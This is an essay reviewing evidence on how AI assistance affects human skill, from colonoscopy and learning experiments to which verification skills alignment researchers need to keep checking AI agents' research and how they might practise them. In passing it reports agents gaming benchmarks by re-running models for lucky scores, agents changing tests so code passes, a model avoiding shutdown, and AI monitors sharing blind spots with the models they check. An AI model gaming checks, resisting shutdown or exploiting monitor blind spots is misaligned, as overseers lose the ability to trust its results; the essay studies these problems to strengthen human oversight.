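Together, the three colonoscopy studies make it unlikely that experienced doctors suffer a large and lasting loss of skill when they keep doing a good share of their work unaided. The studies don't rule out a smaller loss, or one that lasts as long as the doctor keeps using AI. They also don't show how small the unaided share could be, because in all three it was either about half of the work or all of it.

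### Randomised experiments on learning

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, but most of them concern people who are learning something new.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked software developers to write code with Trio, a library they had not used before. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program works on several tasks without waiting for each to finish. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI, which they had known about in advance.

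The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find errors in code and explain them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the experiment, suggests that the group without AI learned to debug by making more mistakes and having to fix them.

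Screen recordings showed large differences within the AI group.

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
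| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. The people who handed over their debugging to the assistant were also the slowest. The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more able or curious may have chosen the better ways.

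*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at the share of work that people do themselves. Its 124 participants solved logic puzzles that required putting six objects in order from a set of clues. They worked without help for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could buy hints, then without help again. Each hint gave the correct position of one object. A hint cost one group a tenth of a point and another group almost twice as much, and a third group could not buy any.

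Between the first and last phases, people without hints sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive hints by 1.66, and those with cheap hints by 1.32. This order is what one would expect if help interfered with learning, but even the largest difference passed only a lenient statistical test. At the end, all three groups were equally accurate, though the group with cheap hints was slower.

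Wu and colleagues then calculated each person's "solo share", the fraction of time on each puzzle spent working before asking for a hint. People with a higher solo share improved more. One extra minute of independent work in the 20 minutes was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. The number of hints alone did not predict improvement after controlling for initial ability.

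This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring the amount of unaided work, and it suggests that working on a problem before asking for help matters more than how often one asks. But the evidence is a correlation, and its lower limit is barely above zero. Persistent people probably think longer before buying a hint and also learn more. The hints also gave less help than a modern chatbot would, since a person who bought one still had to place the other five objects.

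### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that most adults already have. In three experiments with 1,222 online participants, the researchers gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction or reading problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. The assistant already had the answers, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone could skip problems. The table covers the last three problems, which everyone did without AI.

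| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without AI throughout | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying answers. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping problems was no longer significant.

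Most of the harm in the second experiment was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the last problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications and 77% for people who never had AI. The AI users chose how to use the assistant, but the groups had done about equally well on the first test.

These results are not skill decay, because people do not forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. The people without AI may also have done better because they had just practised on a dozen problems. These two effects are hard to separate because the AI assistance that may have discouraged people also took away their practice.

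The participants also earned a fixed fee and knew they would not be penalized for wrong answers, whereas a doctor or researcher has better reasons to persist. Even so, the pattern resembles what Budzyń and colleagues suspect in their endoscopists, who may still be able to find polyps but put less effort into searching. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts, since Liu and colleagues tested people only minutes after they lost the assistant.

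### Learning a skill and keeping one

The colonoscopy studies mostly concern keeping a skill, while the experiments with Trio and logic puzzles concern learning one. Liu's experiments used familiar skills but measured performance too soon to show what people keep. A direct answer would require randomly assigning experienced professionals to months of work with and without AI and then testing them, which none of these studies did.

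The evidence that AI use harms learning is stronger than the evidence that it erodes existing skills. The randomised experiments suggest that it harms learning. In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, described by Liu and colleagues, high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it. An experiment by Barcaui on university coursework also found that students who had used AI did worse later. The evidence that people lose skills they already have comes from one disputed observational study, and two others found no loss.

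The gap is plausible because an experienced endoscopist brings thousands of earlier examinations to each unaided case, while a beginner can learn only on the unaided days. Working unaided half the time may be enough for the expert, but it halves the beginner's practice.

Requiring everyone to do the same share of their work without AI would therefore suit nobody very well. In alignment research, senior researchers are somewhat like the endoscopists, while newcomers are closer to Shen and Tamkin's engineers, except that the engineers already knew Python.

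### Help that leaves the thinking to the user

If the harm comes from letting AI do the thinking, a better-designed assistant might prevent it without anyone having to work unaided. Wu and colleagues suggest that software should ask for a first attempt, delay its help, give partial hints or prompt the user to reflect. They also cite a chess study by Poulidis and colleagues, in which the effect of AI depended on whether it told players what to do or only directed their attention.

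Several results support the idea that doing part of the work without AI preserves skill. In Bastani's trial, a version of GPT-4 that guided students through problems reduced but did not eliminate the harm. People who asked Liu's assistant for hints did about as well afterwards as people who had no AI, and so did the more engaged half of Shen and Tamkin's AI group. In these three studies, good use of AI at best roughly matched working without it. But in Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment, students who used AI as a tutor still had an advantage a week later over students who had no AI.

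It may be hard to get people to use such help. Most of Liu's AI users asked for answers, and half of Shen and Tamkin's fell into the three low-scoring patterns even though they knew a quiz was coming. Someone whose assistant gives only hints can open another chatbot that gives answers. Liu and colleagues think a Socratic assistant, which teaches by asking questions, might help a little but would not remove the temptation to hand over the work.

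A professional also has a different aim from a student. An endoscopist wants to find every polyp in the patient, and software that delayed its marker until the doctor had looked for longer could leave that patient worse off. Delayed help makes more sense in training, or where the case can wait.

### AI-free rules proposed in medicine

Medicine has several proposals for preserving skill but little evidence on whether they work. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

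Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule "AI-off practice", periods of ordinary work or simulation with the software disabled, and to measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose regular AI-off sessions for trainees, structured tests of competence, and teaching on flat serrated polyps. These polyps are hard to see, and the two worry that the software helps less with them.

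AI-off sessions resemble what the Polish centres were already doing. Their doctors worked without AI on nearly half of their cases, and detection still fell, whatever the cause. The doctors got no feedback during those months that would have alerted them to the fall. Measuring unaided work separately, as proposed, may therefore matter more than the AI-off hours.

By the standard calculation, a hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations by one doctor before AI was introduced and 800 after to have a good chance of detecting a fall in that doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the three months before AI. A hospital could use its figures to monitor a whole department, but to check individual doctors it would do better to show them all the same recorded examinations, with polyps in known places.

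Another possible rule is to require a minimum number of unaided cases before a trainee gets access to AI. Research on how people learn could help set the number. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Gianotti and colleagues, which estimated that trainees reach an adequate detection rate after about 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women. But this rule would withhold AI from the doctors it helps most. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees and early-career doctors priority access to AI, because they were the only ones who found more polyps with it.

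Their results don't show that this is safe for learning. All the less experienced doctors had done at least 100 unaided colonoscopies before the study, so it included no real beginners. It also had no group of trainees who went without AI. By the last phase the less experienced doctors had been in the study for an average of two years, and after adjustment they were no better at finding polyps unaided than at the start. They may have already reached their best level, or they may have missed progress they would have made without the software. Finding out which would require a comparison group. A reasonable compromise would be to let trainees use AI after a modest number of unaided cases, and to keep scoring them without it.

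Doctors could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Budzyń and colleagues mention such methods, called cognitive forcing, which make people think for themselves before they accept a machine's answer. Recording a judgement first suits cases that can wait, such as an X-ray, but not a live colonoscopy, where the software marks the polyp while the doctor is still looking. It produces an unaided answer for every case without a separate session, so a hospital would soon have enough data to notice a decline in skill.

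But expecting AI help can change the answer a person gives before receiving it. In an experiment on breast X-rays that Budzyń and colleagues cite, readers found significantly fewer cancers when they expected AI support. A doctor who knows that the software will check the next image may write down a first impression and move on. To keep people trying, a hospital would have to score the judgements they record before the AI helps, and it would still need to include occasional cases without AI help.

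## Which research skills must be kept to check AI work

Some of the people who build AI systems worry that using AI will make them worse at checking it. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about working with its AI system, Claude. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. They described checking what Claude produced, especially where mistakes would have serious consequences.

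Anthropic uses the term "paradox of supervision" for a problem its employees face. Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. One employee worried more about losing the ability to check Claude's work than about being unable to work without it. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of thing a talented junior engineer might propose and only an experienced person would recognize as a problem.

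Another employee described a less obvious loss. Someone who tracks down a hard fault by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that is irrelevant to it, and so builds up a picture of how the whole system works. That happens much less when Claude goes straight to the fault.

Other staff were not worried. One said that AI still made them think problems through and had sped up their learning. Another admitted that their software engineering skills had declined but said the skills could come back if needed. A third objected to the idea of "getting rusty" because it implies that coding will go back to how it was. Several compared the change to earlier ones, such as the move to programming languages that manage memory automatically.

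The second and third replies address the worry about fallback skill but not verification, where people may not notice that they need the skill. The comparison with programming languages is also weaker than it looks, because a language handles memory by fixed rules, so programmers seldom need to check it, whereas an AI agent can misunderstand what they wanted. The first reply is a better objection: if directing an AI exercises a person's judgement enough, nobody needs separate practice.

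The survey can't settle this, since Anthropic asked people for their opinions and did not test their skills. Answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to respond. The staff were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which newer models have since surpassed.

### Does checking need the skill of doing?

The argument behind the paradox is that someone has to check the AI's work, and checking it draws on knowledge that people gain and keep by doing such work themselves. People who stop doing the work will therefore get worse at checking it. The argument depends on checking requiring such knowledge, which O'Donnell also assumed when he taught navigators to use the stars. That assumption would be false if people could learn to judge work that they cannot produce, as a restaurant critic can judge a meal without being able to cook it.

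Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested something close to required practice without automation. In three 30-minute sessions, participants in a flight simulation did a tracking task and managed fuel while an automated system handled the engine-status display, and they had to notice when that system failed. In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine task by hand for 10 minutes. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly took over. The remaining participants left the engine task to the automation throughout.

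Everyone was bad at noticing failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then took manual control for 10 minutes detected significantly more failures after the automation resumed than they had before.

Doing the task therefore improved checking, but probably not by restoring a lost skill, since 40 minutes is too short to lose one. The participants may have paid more attention to the engine display after doing the task themselves, or may have been reminded what normal readings looked like. The experiment also ran for only 90 minutes, so it does not show whether the benefit would last until the next day.

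It is also unclear whether the result applies to research. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a US Navy report on similar systems, separates stable tasks from dynamic ones. In a stable task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, the hard part is noticing the event. In a dynamic task, the same change can mean different things at different times. The report classes system monitoring as stable, but interpreting an experiment is dynamic, and a researcher who pays full attention to a graph may still misread it.

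Other research on automation fits the 1996 result but does not extend it to judgement of that kind. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that when automation normally did less of the job in an air traffic control simulation, people were faster to resolve the conflicts it missed. A review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that automation which passes tasks back and forth between person and machine improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation, though it called the research limited.

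### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides much more evidence on supervising AI. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

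An AI model read each session, rated the user's expertise in the task from novice to expert, and judged whether the session had succeeded. A "verified" success also needed hard evidence, such as passing tests. The figures below compare sessions with the same kind of work, value, month and subject.

| Outcome | Novice users | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
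| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up without writing any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These results support the idea that people need to know a subject to supervise an AI working on it, especially when something goes wrong. They give less support to the idea that people need to be able to do the AI's part of the work. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce, and who notices the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

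That evidence suggests that alignment researchers who want to stay good supervisors of AI should worry more about losing their understanding of experiments than their fluency in Python. Most of the gain also came between the novice and intermediate levels, which suggests that researchers can get much of the benefit without being experts.

The method may exaggerate the link between expertise and success. The model rated people's expertise partly on what they asked Claude to verify, and a person who asks Claude to run tests is also more likely to end up with passing tests. The success measure misses errors that nobody noticed, so a session in which the user accepted a subtly wrong analysis could count as a success. These sessions matter most for verification skill.

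### When checking is easier than producing

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Few people could quickly say which two numbers multiply to make 3,599, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 59 × 61 does. A computer program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, however the proof was found. Anthropic's staff chose tasks for Claude partly on this basis, and one of them found Claude "absolutely amazing" wherever checking took little effort compared with creating.

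People may not need to be able to do a task themselves if they can check the result in other ways. A programmer can run tests on AI-written code or have a second AI system review it. Defenders of this view can also point to research that AI systems already do well. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that in March 2026 its agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

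A test covers only what its writer thought of. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that its auditing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It then added tests aimed at those behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Those tests will help next time, but Anthropic could write them only after it learned of the failure.

An AI reviewer can raise objections that nobody listed in advance, but it may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work, especially if both are copies of one model. If it does, their agreement is weaker evidence that the work is correct than it seems.

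Checking is therefore easiest where answers are easy to score, which is not the case in much of alignment research. Two studies from 2026 show the difference. One gave AI agents open questions, and the other gave them scores to improve.

### Agents with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike the data it learned from. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model, and computers for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

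The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two finished papers. The authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents mostly made errors of judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the second project, the agent abandoned all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". The code worked, so software tests would not have caught the mistake.

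The agents had access to a reviewing agent and to outside AI reviewing tools, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including the point about six failed attempts. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The human experts added a sense of which objections mattered most.

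This is evidence for keeping human judgement, but it has large gaps. There were only two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the AI reviewers recognise poor research or simply reject everything. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. They repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures, though that agent found realistic data. They plan further runs with newer models.

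The experiment also does not test the middle step of the supervision argument. Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as graders because those authors had spent months on the same questions. The choice was reasonable, but without a comparison group of experts who had never worked on those questions, the results can't show how much doing the research improved the reviewing.

### Agents with a score to improve

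The outcome was very different when people had already decided what to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each kind, five agents worked for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained a model for about half an hour per attempt and tried to raise its score on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The best methods also improved scores on benchmarks that the agents had never seen.

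Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

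Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, it is hard to argue from these results that people need to keep practising proposing training methods for problems that already have good benchmarks.

Setting up the benchmarks took human judgement. Chen and colleagues chose the ten problems, and they accepted a benchmark only after reading about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers themselves. They also decided how many benchmarks the agents had to improve at once. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the results did not carry over to others.

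One result in the appendix shows why someone still has to look closely at the numbers. Chen and colleagues automatically rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general tasks. Every method they reported passed this check, yet scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check missed these drops because it could detect only those of more than about 11 to 13 points.

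If the methods did no harm, each score would be as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that suggests, because several of the ten problems shared the same untrained model for comparison. But the pattern still suggests real harm that the automatic check missed. Chen and colleagues themselves report the falls and say that the check rules out only a collapse in ability.

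They also caution that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to score. The agents in the two studies used the same model, so the difference in their success probably depended a lot on whether people had already worked out what counted as a good answer.

### Four questions for each skill

A laboratory that wants to protect verification skill has to choose which skills to practise, since nobody has time to practise everything. Four questions help with the choice:

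- Does the skill catch errors that other checks miss?
- Does it fade without use?
- Can an independent tool replace it? A tool is independent if it is unlikely to share the faults of the AI that did the work.
- Does doing the task improve a person's judgement of someone else's attempt at it?

The case for practice is strongest when the answer to the third question is no and the answers to the others are yes. The table applies the questions to seven skills used in alignment research. No study seems to have tested these skills in alignment researchers, so the answers are judgements based on the evidence above and on research in other professions.

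| Skill | Catches errors others miss | Fades without use | An independent tool can replace it | Doing improves judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing a question and what would refute it | Yes | Probably | Poorly | Probably |
| Choosing controls and baselines | Yes | Probably | Partly | Probably |
| Statistical judgement | Yes | Probably | For calculations, not for interpretation | Somewhat |
| Reading raw data and transcripts | Yes | Partly | Partly | The two are the same task |
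| Predicting results | Sometimes | Unknown | Partly | Probably |
| Debugging | Only faults that cause no visible error | Probably | Mostly | Probably |
| Small reimplementations | Yes | Probably | Mostly | Probably |

"Probably" appears often under fading because these are thinking skills, which fade faster than manual ones in the research on forgetting, but that research provides little evidence on how quickly people lose a skill as broad as framing a question.

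### Skills that tools replace poorly

The case for keeping a skill is strongest for framing questions. A researcher has to decide what a hypothesis predicts and what result would show that it is false. The agent that declared a detector impossible had not done this properly, because six failed attempts don't show that a seventh would fail. Benchmarks and software tests start from a fixed question, so they cannot show that it was the wrong one.

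Anthropic's staff said they mostly kept high-level design for themselves, so they were still practicing it. They may get less practice in future, because the share of the company's Claude Code sessions that involved designing or planning code rose from 1% to about 10% between February and August 2025.

Controls and baselines are the comparisons researchers need to interpret a result. Suppose a model lies less often after training on examples of honesty. Any extra training might have had that effect, so a researcher needs to compare the model with a second one that has had the same amount of training on neutral text.

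In the personas project in Kirgis's study, the agent's main claim failed such a comparison when the agent gave a rival method the same training budget. The agent ran that test after an AI reviewer had rejected an earlier draft and asked for stronger experiments, so AI can do part of this check. Based on those reviews, AI seems better at asking for standard comparisons than at judging which missing comparison is fatal.

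Statistical judgement means knowing how far to trust a number. Software can work out a margin of error, but somebody has to notice that ten results all show a harmless-looking drop, or that a result is the best of many attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top one would typically look about 2.6 standard errors better than it really was. Agents can exploit this by re-running the same model in the hope of a lucky score. An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in Chen's study as cheating, and 26 of those were re-runs of this kind.

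A researcher could practise this skill on finished results without running any experiments, so it is one of the easier skills to keep. For the same reason, doing the calculations by hand probably adds little.

### Reading raw data and predicting results

An average score can hide a broken test. A benchmark might mark correct answers as wrong, or a model might reach a high score by refusing every question. People find these faults by reading the questions and answers, as Chen and colleagues did before they accepted a benchmark.

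A sample of 25 is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. The chance of seeing at least one example of a fault is 1 − (1 − p)^25, where p is the share of examples that have it. That chance is 93% if one example in ten has the fault, but only 22% if one in a hundred does.

In Chen's study, AI scanned the records of all 1,601 attempts, which no team could have read in full. But the check was not independent, because Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases of cheating and the suspected agents were also Claude Opus 4.8. It makes sense for AI to read everything and for people to read a random sample, including records that the AI has passed as clean. People who stop reading records will probably still be able to read them, but may forget what a normal one looks like.

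Predicting a result means writing down what an experiment will probably show before seeing the outcome. Researchers who do this can catch errors that would otherwise look plausible. If a researcher expects a training method to cut lying from 40% of answers to about 30%, and the graph shows 2%, the surprise is a reason to look for a bug. Without the prediction, the researcher might take the same graph as a success.

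Researchers also get feedback on their forecasting, because every experiment shows whether the forecast was right. Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. Of the eleven who answered a question about engineering, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents got past every obstacle but one, so people who study AI for a living had underrated what it could build.

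An AI can also predict results, but if it designed the experiment, its prediction may contain the same mistake as the design. There is no direct evidence on how fast people lose the ability to predict results, or on whether practising prediction makes them better at reviewing other people's experiments.

### Debugging and reimplementing

Debugging may need less protection than it first seems to, because most bugs make a program crash or fail a test, and agents now fix that kind well. In Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. Debugging seems the most obvious skill to protect because Anthropic's staff hand it to Claude more often than any other, with 55% using Claude for it every day, and because the developers who had AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind on debugging questions.

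The bugs that matter for verification let the program run but make its answer wrong, such as when a script accidentally trains a model on the questions it will later be tested on. Researchers should practise looking for these bugs and can leave crashes to the agent. But looking for ordinary bugs may be how people learn the system well enough to suspect a hidden one, as the employee who missed that incidental learning believed. Nobody has measured how much ordinary debugging an experienced researcher needs to keep doing.

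A small reimplementation means rewriting the core of an experiment from its description and checking that it gives the same numbers. This catches cases where the code does something different from what the paper claims. Reimplementing also forces a person to make every choice the original researcher made, including those the description left out.

This skill probably takes the most resources to practise of the seven and is among the easiest to replace. Kirgis and colleagues note that AI agents can now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago, and a laboratory could have an AI from another developer write the second version. In Chen's study, an AI monitor compared each method's code with its written description before the method could run.

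A reimplementation can also mislead. One of the AI reviewers in Kirgis's study objected that an agent had beaten its own versions of rival methods, which is weaker evidence than beating the inventors' released code. Experienced researchers could therefore reimplement an experiment only when its result is important and surprising. Newcomers have more reason to do it often, because they are still learning which choices an experiment involves.

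## Forms of unassisted practice for alignment researchers

No AI laboratory is publicly known to require its working alignment researchers to practise without AI. Training programmes and employers have rules about working without AI for people entering the field, and a few software engineers have set such rules for themselves. A laboratory that wanted regular unassisted practice would have to design its own programme, though it could borrow from airport security, safety research and these training programmes.

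### What training programmes ask

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London that teaches the coding skills used in AI safety research. Participants work through exercises in pairs, and on one day they build GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from scratch. ARENA received 571 applications for its May–June 2026 course and chose participants using a coding test and interviews. The 26 people who finished rated their confidence that they could build a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and the average rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of 10. Self-ratings like these proved unreliable among pilots and surgeons.

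ARENA used to advise people to do the exercises without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, because writing out details such as matrix multiplications by hand gives a better understanding of how a model works. But in *New ARENA material* (February 2026), the course's founder, Callum McDougall, generally favors more people using AI to get through the material faster and completing only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

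He added exercises on how research goes wrong, because AI agents write decent first drafts of code and tests but may later change the tests so that the code passes. In one exercise, learners work out why a steering experiment failed. In steering, researchers try to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. In another exercise, learners examine two well-known demonstrations of misbehaviour, including one in which a model avoided being switched off, and test whether the behaviour is misaligned or has a harmless explanation, such as confusion.

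This moves practice from writing code to judging results, where the case for keeping skills is strongest. The advice to pick the worthwhile exercises is its weak point, because newcomers will have trouble telling which those are. The 2026 participants most often asked for more material on coding with agents, but some also wanted clearer guidance on baselines and statistical significance, which they would need to check an agent's work.

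MATS, a research programme that gives new alignment researchers a mentor for 12 weeks, restricts applicants' use of AI but lists no similar rule for the research itself. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, applicants for the winter 2027 round may not use a language model to write any part of their application unless a work test or form allows it. MATS monitors for AI use and may disqualify applicants.

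Research taste is the ability to pick questions and methods that turn out to be worthwhile. The nearest thing to a published exercise in it is also an entry test. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* (2025) describes a research task of 12 to 20 hours that applicants to one MATS group had to complete and write up. People do this once, so it cannot maintain a skill.

Stricter rules exist outside alignment. A university software-engineering course's *Policy on use of AI* (2026) forbids AI tools on several pieces of coursework. The ban covers tools that suggest the next line of code and chatbots that only answer questions. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* does the same for a computer security contest. Its organisers argue that beginners lose the motivation to learn when their peers have ChatGPT solve a challenge in one go. Any laboratory's rule would have to name the forbidden tools, as both of these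 do, because a researcher who closes the chatbot may still have an editor that completes every line.

### Hiring tests

In February 2025, 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications* reported that Anthropic asked all applicants not to use AI assistants, partly to evaluate their "non-AI-assisted communication skills". By July, Anthropic had replaced this with a rule for each hiring stage (Fortune, 2025). The table follows Anthropic's guidance, *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025).

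| Stage | Rule on AI |
|---|---|
| Application form and CV | Write the first draft alone, then refine it with Claude |
| Take-home test | None, unless the instructions allow it |
| Preparing for interviews | Encouraged |
| Live interview | None, unless the interviewer allows it |

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* describes a hiring process of up to five rounds of interviews and tests. The ban is easiest to enforce in live interviews, because someone is watching.

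One Anthropic team allowed AI in its take-home test and then struggled to keep the test useful. Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the test, which he wrote for performance engineers, who make AI models run faster. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people have taken it since early 2024, and it helped Anthropic hire dozens of them.

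By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude Code. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume found where the model began to struggle, started the new version there and cut the time limit to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 later matched the best human result, which came from someone who had used an earlier Claude heavily.

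Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume did not want to, because a ban would be hard to enforce and because people still do important work alongside AI on the job. Others suggested requiring candidates to beat Claude by a wide margin. He rejected that too, because people typically spend half of the two hours reading the problem, and someone directing Claude would always be catching up with what it had already done.

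Hume replaced the test with puzzles that use a tiny, unusual set of instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the one he tried it on. Candidates' early scores matched the quality of their past work well, but the puzzles don't resemble the job. Newer models may now be able to solve them, as Hume expected would eventually happen.

Hume, writing about hiring, says that performance engineers now mostly do difficult debugging, design systems and work out how to verify that the systems are correct, and that these skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. Alignment laboratories would face the same difficulty, but a laboratory training its own staff has more time and a shared background. It can also use exercises that AI can do, because practice only has to make people use the skill, whereas a hiring test has to distinguish people's ability from that of the AI they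 might be using.

### Voluntary AI-free days

Fotis Adamakis, a software engineer, does not use AI on Mondays. In *No AI Mondays*, Adamakis (2025) says he adopted the rule after he had to test web components with an unfamiliar tool. When he could not tell why a test had failed, he let AI fix it, and noticed that he was not learning. On Mondays he now works on a problem until he solves it. On other days he uses AI for work he already understands, such as routine code, and works out unfamiliar things himself.

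In *Don't Outsource the Learning*, Osmani (2026) recommends smaller habits spread through the week. He suggests that engineers write two or three sentences on what they think the problem is before asking AI for a fix. He also suggests that they occasionally recreate a piece of AI-written code from scratch to find out how much skill they have lost.

Neither engineer measured whether the habit worked. A whole day a week is also a large share of working time (20%), and it exercises only the skills that Monday's tasks need, which may not include judging results.

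### Five formats for a laboratory

The five formats below are proposals for regular practice by working researchers. The last column of the table gives the closest existing equivalent to each, none of which is a recurring requirement for alignment researchers. The times are estimates.

| Format | What it needs | Time | Feedback | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design before AI | A research question with a known but unseen result | 1 hour | A colleague's score, and the real result | Osmani's advice to write a hypothesis first |
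| Small experiment from scratch | A description, data and an expected answer | 1 hour to 2 days | Whether the numbers match | ARENA's exercises |
| Planted flaws | Short reports or pieces of code, some with one fault | 5 minutes each | The answer, straight after each one | False weapons in airport X-rays |
| Blind audit | A model that a colleague may have trained to misbehave | 1 to 3 days | The colleague reveals the defect | A published research exercise |
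| Session without notice | A way to switch AI off for one person | 2 hours | Comparison with scheduled sessions | None found |

**Design before AI.** The researcher reads a one-page question and writes down a hypothesis, the comparisons needed to test it, how many runs to do, what numbers to expect and what result would show the hypothesis to be wrong. They see an AI system's design for the same question only afterwards, because a first suggestion shapes what people go on to consider. Osmani cites a 2026 study in which people who had AI at the start of a task made worse decisions even when they did the rest themselves, though he gives no figures. The exercise is hard to score because two good researchers may disagree about a design.

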